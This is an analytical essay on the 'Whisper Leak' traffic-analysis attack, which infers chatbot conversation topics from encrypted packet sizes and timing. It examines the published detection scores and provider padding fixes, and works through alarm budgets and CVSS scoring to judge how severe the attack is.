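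LightGBM scored 97.5% on unpadded traffic in the second collection, 6.2 points higher than the 91.3% it scored on the same Microsoft-hosted model in the main experiment. Padding lowered its score by 4.6 points, which is less than the gap between the two collections, so LightGBM still scored higher on padded traffic in the second collection than on unpadded traffic in the first.

This does not invalidate the padding result, because parallel collection is meant to cancel changes that affect both conditions, such as a software update. But it shows that the 92.9% figure means little without the 97.5% it was measured against.

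Class proportions are the easiest possible cause to examine. McDonald and Bar Or say they did not resample the classes in the padding test, but they do not report what share of the traces were target traces. That share was probably about 46% in the main experiment.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It converts the two padding-test AUPRC scores to a target share of 46%, for several possible shares in the original test. To keep the conversion simple, it assumes that a detector flags target traces at a constant multiple of the rate for comparison traces, whatever the threshold.

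| Target share in the padding test | Unpadded, converted | Padded, converted |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| 46% | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| 76% | 91.3% | 77.9% |

If three-quarters of the test traces were on the target topic, class proportions would explain the whole mismatch. Padding would also look much more effective, removing nearly everything that sizes reveal, because 77.9% is close to the 77.2% that LightGBM scored from timing alone in the main experiment. If the target share was instead 9.6%, as in the researchers' larger dataset (a ratio of 9.4 to 1), the mismatch would be even harder to explain, and padding would have achieved very little. These conversions are approximate because real detectors do not keep a constant ratio. McDonald and Bar Or could publish the actual share, which is a single number.

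### How 92.9% could be "no longer a practical risk"

Microsoft said it had verified that padding on its Azure service reduces the attack to levels "we consider no longer a practical risk". McDonald and Bar Or are slightly more careful, adding "likely" and limiting the judgement to current attack techniques. An AUPRC of 92.9% does not seem to support either statement well.

The best argument for padding comes from the paper's projections for a topic with 10,000 other conversations for each target conversation. At 20% recall, projected precision was 100% for all 17 models with a best AUPRC of 97.1% or more. It was at most 1.5% for the other 11 models, whose best AUPRC was 93.4% or less. If padded traffic behaves like traffic from those 11, nearly all the conversations the observer flags would be false positives.

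But unpadded GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service was already one of the 11, with a projected precision of 100% at 5% recall, 2.3% at 10% and 1.5% at 20%. By this argument, it posed little practical risk before the fix, except from an observer content to catch one target conversation in 20. The projections also rest on very few errors. At 20% recall, the projected precision is probably 1.5% rather than 100% because of three misclassified Quora questions.

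An invented example shows why the AUPRC cannot settle whether a defence works. The test has equal numbers of target and comparison traces. Without a defence, the detector catches 90% of targets at a false positive rate of one in a million. Loosening the threshold to catch the remaining 10% lowers precision linearly with recall, down to 50% when the detector flags every trace. The AUPRC is 97.5%.

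Defence A makes precision start to fall at 72% recall instead of 90%. Defence B spreads false alarms evenly, so precision is 93% at every threshold. Both defences lower the AUPRC to 93%.

| | AUPRC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at 20% recall, 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.5% | 90% | 95% |
| Defence A | 93% | 73% | 95% |
| Defence B | 93% | 13% | 0.1% |

Defence A gives almost no protection against someone looking for a rare topic, because the detector still works as well as before at the strict thresholds such an observer would use. Defence B makes the same detector useless for finding rare topics. Microsoft's drop of 4.6 points is compatible with either result.

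Recall on padded traffic at a very low false positive rate, such as one in 100,000, would decide between the two defences in the example. Showing that a threshold meets that rate would take about 300,000 comparison traces with no false positives. A test with about 2,300 comparison traces can still help, because a false positive rate of 1% would mean roughly 23 false alarms, enough for a reasonable estimate, and recall at that rate already separates the two defences. McDonald and Bar Or don't report recall on padded traffic at either rate, though they could calculate it at 1% from the data they have.

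### What the providers deployed

After Weiss and colleagues told Cloudflare about their attack, the company's engineers reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. They then added padding and concluded that the attacker "essentially loses the required input signal", but they didn't publish scores from before and after the change. Their conclusion is reasonable for an attack that reconstructs sentences from exact token lengths. A topic classifier can work with much rougher information, so padding that stops the reconstruction attack may only weaken the classifier.

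The fixes of August to October 2025 followed Microsoft's warnings. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed messages, and Microsoft later adopted the same approach on Azure. Mistral added a field called "p", which its *Changelog* (2025) dates to 27 August, slightly earlier than the date McDonald and Bar Or give. McDonald and Bar Or do not describe xAI's fix.

Microsoft describes OpenAI's field as random text of variable length, but according to *Streaming events*, OpenAI's reference page for developers, the field is meant to "normalize the size of streamed chunks", which could mean making them equal. Equal sizes would protect better, because an observer could average out random variation. Microsoft's measurement applies to its own random version.

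Padding can also cause compatibility problems. Mistral warns that the new field may break applications that expect an exact message format. Zhang and colleagues consider such problems a bigger obstacle than implementing padding, and note that popular tools for building chatbots do not support padding.

OpenAI adds padding by default but lets developers turn it off. The documentation reproduced in LangChain's *StreamOptions*, a page for users of a software library, suggests turning it off to save bandwidth if the developer trusts the network between the application and OpenAI. But an observer near the user may be watching a different connection.

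### Padding that ends at the application

When a company builds a chatbot on someone else's model, each answer travels from the model provider to the company's server and then to the user. The provider's padding covers only the first leg. The company's server discards the padding and usually sends the text on one token at a time, so an observer on the user's Wi-Fi sees unpadded packets.

Zhang and colleagues tested this arrangement with a chatbot on their own vLLM server, simulating padding on the provider's side. Their classifier still identified the disease or the type of contract clause about 90% of the time. The traffic they classified no longer contained any padding, so these figures don't measure how well padding works. The result shows that users of products built on a provider's models can remain exposed after the provider announces a fix.

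Batching can disappear in the same way, which helps explain why the classifier did better on the chatbot built on GPT than on GPT-4o's API.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate the effect of padding if it covered the observed connection. They report that padding reduces accuracy to the level reached with token counts alone. By their figures, that would be about 11% for diseases on the GPT-based chatbot, which is close to guessing, but 73% on DeepSeek's website, where the number of tokens arriving together still reveals a good deal. The value of padding depends on what else the service leaks, so a result for one provider does not carry over to another.

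### Testing the current defences

The current defences also remain largely unmeasured, because there are no new topic tests on commercial services. Pouryousef and colleagues discuss padding, batching and dummy packets in their September benchmark but leave testing them to future work. They argue that a defence has to reshape the whole traffic pattern, because an observer can combine sizes, timing and bursts. McDonald and Bar Or tested defences only one at a time, but other researchers could use the benchmark's public traces to simulate combinations.

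OpenAI's option to turn padding off also makes a live test possible. Researchers could send each prompt twice, once with padding and once without, in random order and over the same days. Both sets would then have the same class proportions, and researchers could measure how much protection the padding gives by comparing a retrained classifier's recall on the two sets at a 1% false positive rate.

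## Judging severity from laboratory results

A detector can score 98% in a laboratory without being a practical threat. Inferring a real threat from a high score requires five premises, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

1. The tested topic is the one an observer cares about. This is plausible for a short list of known questions and unproven for a broad subject such as political dissent.
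2. The score reflects the leak and not a shortcut. This is probably true of the models with near-perfect scores.
3. The false positive rate is known well enough. It may be for a common topic, but it is not for a rare one.
4. Live traffic resembles the test. Nobody has checked this for chatbot topics.
5. The observer can act on the alarms. This depends on who the observer is.

If one premise fails, the score no longer supports the conclusion, but the threat may still be real.

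The best reason to doubt that an observer can act on the alarms is that a flagged conversation is still encrypted, so the observer can't read it to check whether the alarm is correct. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that traffic analysis does not attribute a conversation to a user. An internet provider knows whose name is on the account, but not who in the household was typing. An observer who can get the text by searching the person's phone or demanding the chatbot company's records might not need a classifier.

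But searching everybody's phone takes too many resources, and a classifier can help choose whose phone to search. On Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast, Bar Or described a powerful entity that flags a conversation without understanding its contents and then apprehends the person. An authority that can question people on slight suspicion does not need to check an alarm first, but a prosecutor who needs evidence or a blackmailer who needs the actual secret does. The premise therefore holds for some of the most dangerous observers and fails for many others.

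### An alarm budget for one day

An alarm budget compares the number of alarms a detector would raise with the number an observer can investigate. Suppose a network carries 10 million chatbot conversations a day, of which 1,000 are on the target topic. A detector with 20% recall would raise 200 true alarms a day. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate, which could be as high as about 0.128% even for a *Whisper Leak* detector that made no false positives in its test. The last column assumes that each investigator works eight hours a day and spends an hour on each alarm.

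| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Investigators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.128% | 200 | 12,800 | 1.5% | 1,625 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 17% | 150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 100 | 67% | 38 |
| 1 in a million | 200 | 10 | 95% | 26 |

The published test results are compatible with every row. An observer with 20 investigators could follow up 160 alarms a day. If they picked alarms at random, they would find two or three real cases a day under the conditions in the first row and about 152 under those in the last.

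Software might do some of this work. Zhang and colleagues used about 150 hours of graphics-processor time and paid $55 in fees to reconstruct 1,200 conversations, or seven and a half minutes of processor time each. At that rate, 68 processors could handle all 13,000 alarms in the first row in a day, while reconstructing all 10 million conversations in a day would take about 52,000. However, their method starts from stored conversations that resemble the trace, so its reconstruction of a false alarm might well read like a conversation about the target topic.

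News coverage can make it hard to tell how many alarms a detector would raise. SecurityWeek's *‘Whisper Leak’ LLM Side-Channel Attack Infers User Prompt Topics* reported that 17 of the 28 models reached "over 98% accuracy", but that figure was the AUPRC. A detector that correctly classified 98% of target conversations and 98% of all others would catch 980 of the 1,000 target conversations but also raise 200,000 false alarms a day.

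Pouryousef and colleagues call their benchmark a risk assessment, but they give no base rate or number of alarms. Their results allow a rough estimate of how well an observer could find adversarial requests. If the categories are numbered in the order the researchers list them, the classifier found 71% of these requests with a precision of 66%, in a test where one trace in six was adversarial. This implies a false positive rate of about 7.2%. On the example network, with 1,000 adversarial requests a day, the classifier would raise about 710 true alarms and 720,000 false ones. It was not designed for this job, and a stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but an accuracy of 67% on six balanced classes is very far from what a usable detector of rare requests would need.

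An eavesdropper on a small network sees too little traffic to catch a rare topic often. McDonald agreed on the podcast that the attack is possible "in principle" on shared Wi-Fi in a hotel or coffee shop. Training takes little computing power, since Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier in about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. But if a hotel's guests have 200 chatbot conversations a day and one in 10,000 is on the target topic, there is one target conversation every 50 days. At 20% recall, the detector would catch one every 250 days and raise as many as 64 false alarms in that time. The low traffic might not matter to someone watching one particular guest.

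### Several conversations by the same person

McDonald and Bar Or suggest that an observer could learn more by watching several conversations by one user. How much more depends heavily on the false positive rate and on whether the detector's errors are independent.

Take someone who has five conversations on the target topic, and a detector with 10% recall. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the five is

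1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Now take someone who never mentions the topic but has 1,000 conversations over a year or two. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

The person who asked about the topic presumably has ordinary conversations too. If they have 1,000 of those in addition to the five about the topic, the chance of at least one flag is 78%, compared with 63% for the person who never asked. A single flag in a long history is therefore very weak evidence that someone asked about the topic. If the false positive rate were one in a million, the chances would be 41% for the person who asked and 0.1% for the person who didn't, and a flag would be strong evidence.

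An observer can do better by looking for flags close together. Someone who has five conversations in a row on the target topic has about an 8% chance of being flagged at least twice. For five innocent conversations, at the 0.1% false-positive rate, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. Repeated observation helps most in this case, because two flags close together are much stronger evidence than either one alone.

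But this assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the 0.1% false-positive rate is an average over two groups: the 1% of people who work in fraud prevention, for whom the detector wrongly flags 10% of conversations, and everyone else, whom it never wrongly flags. The chance that a randomly chosen innocent user gets at least one flag in 1,000 conversations then falls from 63% to 1%, but each fraud specialist gets about 100 flags. These specialists have an 8% chance of two or more flags in five conversations, the same as a real target. Averaged over all innocent users, that chance is about 80 times higher than with independent errors. An observer who counts flags would therefore be most likely to mistake people who work to prevent money laundering for real targets.

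Correlation also affects recall. Someone who always asks in a style that the detector misses faces no extra risk by asking again. In the extreme case, where the detector catches either all of a person's target conversations or none, the chance of at least one flag stays at 10% however often the person asks.

To measure how strongly the errors are correlated, researchers need many conversations from each of many people, and no topic test has used such data. The donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan could supply the prompts, if the donors' consent allows it.

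Stored traffic gives an observer more conversations per person. Bar Or pointed out on the podcast that someone could record traffic now and train a classifier later, so a fix doesn't protect traffic that has already been recorded. The observer still needs labelled traces from the service as it was when the traffic was recorded. Someone who recorded traffic in early 2025 but collected no training data then would now have to imitate a service whose models and packet format may have changed.

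### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

How much precision an observer needs depends on what mistakes cost. Let B be the observer's benefit from acting on a true alarm, C the cost of acting on a false one, and p the precision. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile for the observer if

pB > (1 − p)C

With 200 true alarms and 12,800 false ones, this holds when the eavesdropper gains more than 64 times as much from a true alarm as it loses from a false one. A state that screens for follow-up surveillance may easily meet that condition. If following up means adding a name to a watch list, a false alarm does the state almost no harm, and a precision of 1.5% might be acceptable. The harm to people wrongly flagged can range from closer monitoring to arrest, but C does not include it unless someone can penalize the state for it.

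Other observers suffer more from their own mistakes. An employer who dismisses the wrong person may face a lawsuit. A blackmailer who threatens someone over a conversation that never took place reveals the scheme and gets nothing. An advertiser loses only the price of an ad, but has little use for a detector that finds one rare topic and misses 80% of the people interested in it.

A censor could go beyond passive observation and use the detector to cut off conversations while the answer is still arriving. At a false positive rate of 0.128%, the censor would interrupt about one in 780 innocent conversations. Most of the affected users would probably blame the chatbot or the Wi-Fi, so the censor might accept these errors.

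These differences make it hard to say whether a partial defence reduces harm. Suppose padding raises the false positive rate at 20% recall from one in a million to one in 1,000. Precision on the example network falls from 95% to 2%, which is a large improvement by technical measures. The defence has worked if the observer then gives up. But if the observer keeps acting on every flag, the detector still catches 200 target conversations a day, while false alarms rise from 10 to about 10,000. A less accurate detector can therefore do more harm to users whose government doesn't care about false alarms.

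### Practical, moderate or not worth fixing

Assessments of *Whisper Leak* differ on how serious it is. McDonald and Bar Or conclude that their results confirm the attack's practical risk, and Microsoft called it "a practical threat, not just a theoretical one" in its announcement. Yet Microsoft rated the risk to its own services as moderate before fixing them. These judgements can both be right, because an attack can be feasible and still do limited damage to most users, but neither comes with a calculation that would let an outsider check it.

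Some providers declined to introduce a fix, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. McDonald and Bar Or do not name them and say only that the reasons varied. It is also unclear how many refused. The researchers write that they notified 28 providers, but 28 is the number of models they tested, and their results table lists only 11 hosts. Four of those 11 had introduced fixes by November 2025.

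A provider's refusal to fix the leak is weak evidence that the leak is harmless. The provider might have done the calculation above and concluded that the alarms would be useless, or it might not have wanted to change a message format that its customers' software depends on. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack in the wild, but this is also weak evidence, because a passive observer leaves nothing for a victim or a provider to find.

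A provider can decide to act without first knowing how severe the attack is. On the podcast, McDonald described padding as extremely easy and cheap to add, and recommended combining it with batches of ten tokens. If that is roughly right, even a small chance that a government is using the attack justifies adding it. The compatibility problems are a reason to introduce padding carefully, but for most providers they probably don't justify leaving it out.

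### Easier ways to learn what someone asked

The severity of a leak also depends on what an observer could learn by other means. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chat platforms for third-party trackers, the scripts that analytics and advertising companies place on other companies' pages. Twenty-one platforms passed conversation titles to trackers, and nine passed on the user's prompts word for word.

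The cause is mostly a practice carried over from ordinary websites, where trackers routinely read page titles such as "Men's Running Shoes". Many chatbot platforms title each chat's web page with a short summary of the question, which can include someone's symptoms. You.com put the prompt itself in the page's web address.

The trackers often also learned who the user was. Of the 21 platforms, 19 sent the user's email address to a tracker, in some cases in scrambled form. On 15 of them, the same company received both the address and the title or prompt. The leaks included prompts to health chatbots about anxiety and poor sleep, and prompts to legal chatbots about immigration status. The researchers had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate these prompts for the test.

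A tracker has a large advantage over a topic classifier because it receives the text itself, so there is no false positive rate to estimate or base rate to consider. One recorded request containing the user's prompt proves that the platform sent it, whereas similar confidence in a detector for a rare topic requires hundreds of thousands of error-free traces. Bekos and colleagues measured only from the eastern United States, in May 2026, and consented to all tracking, so their counts may not hold elsewhere or for people who refuse consent.

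The two leaks also reach different parties. Data sent to trackers is encrypted on its way to companies such as Google and Meta, so an internet provider cannot read it. A government with legal power over one of those companies, or over the chatbot's operator, might be able to demand the text, but a government without that power may have only the encrypted traffic. Traffic analysis therefore adds almost nothing to what advertisers already get from trackers, but it could be the easiest source to obtain for a state that monitors citizens who use a foreign chatbot.

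Protections against network eavesdroppers barely overlap with protections against scripts on the chatbot's own page. Microsoft suggests that worried users connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the chatbot traffic from the local network and the internet provider, though the VPN company can then observe it. A VPN does not stop a script on the page, and blocking the script leaves the sizes and timing of the answer unchanged.

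Companies' responses to the tracker study were also mixed. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question during the study. Of the other platforms, one fixed the problem after Bekos and colleagues reported it, four forwarded the report internally, and two acknowledged it. If companies are slow to stop sending prompts to advertisers word for word, we can't infer much about how serious a statistical leak is from their reluctance to fix it.

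### What a standard severity score leaves out

Security teams often rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and those from 7.0 to 8.9 as high. McDonald and Bar Or do not give a CVSS score or explain which scale "moderate" belongs to.

The score begins with questions about how hard the attack is. In a summary of version 4.0, the security company Rapid7 (2023) lists them as the attacker's location, the complexity of the attack, any special conditions, the privileges the attacker needs and whether a user must take part. These questions apply reasonably well to traffic analysis. The observer needs a place on the network path, which is a special condition, but doesn't need an account on the victim's device.

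The impact is hard to measure. CVSS divides it into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the leak affects only confidentiality. An analyst could rate that impact low, because the observer learns a single fact about a conversation, or high, because that fact could send someone to prison. This choice may be enough to raise the leak's overall severity from medium to high.

Neither choice depends on how often the detector is right, so a detector with a precision of 95% and one with a precision of 1.5% could get the same score. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that manages CVSS, explains in its *User Guide* to version 3.1 that the impact is what an attacker gains from successful exploitation. Success is easy to recognise when a flaw lets someone read a database, but a classifier labels some conversations correctly and others incorrectly, and the observer does not know which.

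The CVSS score leaves out false alarms because a wrongly flagged person had no secret for the detector to reveal. That person may still be questioned, but CVSS would record no loss of confidentiality. On the example network, it would count the 200 true alarms a day and leave out up to 12,800 false ones.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification of CVSS version 4.0, does allow some adjustment. The base score assumes the worst about current threats and the user's circumstances, and an organisation can then change those assumptions. A charity that advises refugees could keep the worst case, while a company whose chatbot answers questions about printers could assume a lower risk. The adjusted score reflects who is at risk, but it still doesn't include recall or a false positive rate. A CVSS score is therefore useful for deciding which team should look at the problem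 first, but it needs to be used with an alarm budget.

### What a study should report

Most of what a reader needs to judge severity is already in the researchers' files. A study should report at least the following:

- **The observer and the intended use.** State who is watching, what they would do with a flag, and what a mistake would cost them and the person flagged.
- **The topic and its edges.** Publish the target prompts, say who wrote them, and give the false positive rate on near misses separately from the rate on ordinary conversations.
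- **Counts beside every percentage.** A *Whisper Leak* entry of "100% precision" could have read "no false positives in about 2,343 comparison traces, so a rate of at most 0.128%".
- **Recall at thresholds fixed before the test**, with the number of distinct target prompts as well as the number of recordings.
- **Simple baselines.** Give the chance level, the share of target traces, and the score from answer length alone.
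- **The exact service.** Name the model, host and interface, the dates of collection, and whether padding or batching was on.
- **How errors cluster.** Report results by prompt and, where possible, by user, so that readers can tell whether repeated flags are independent evidence.
- **An alarm budget at several base rates**, including one taken from data on what people actually ask, with the upper limit on false alarms in every row.
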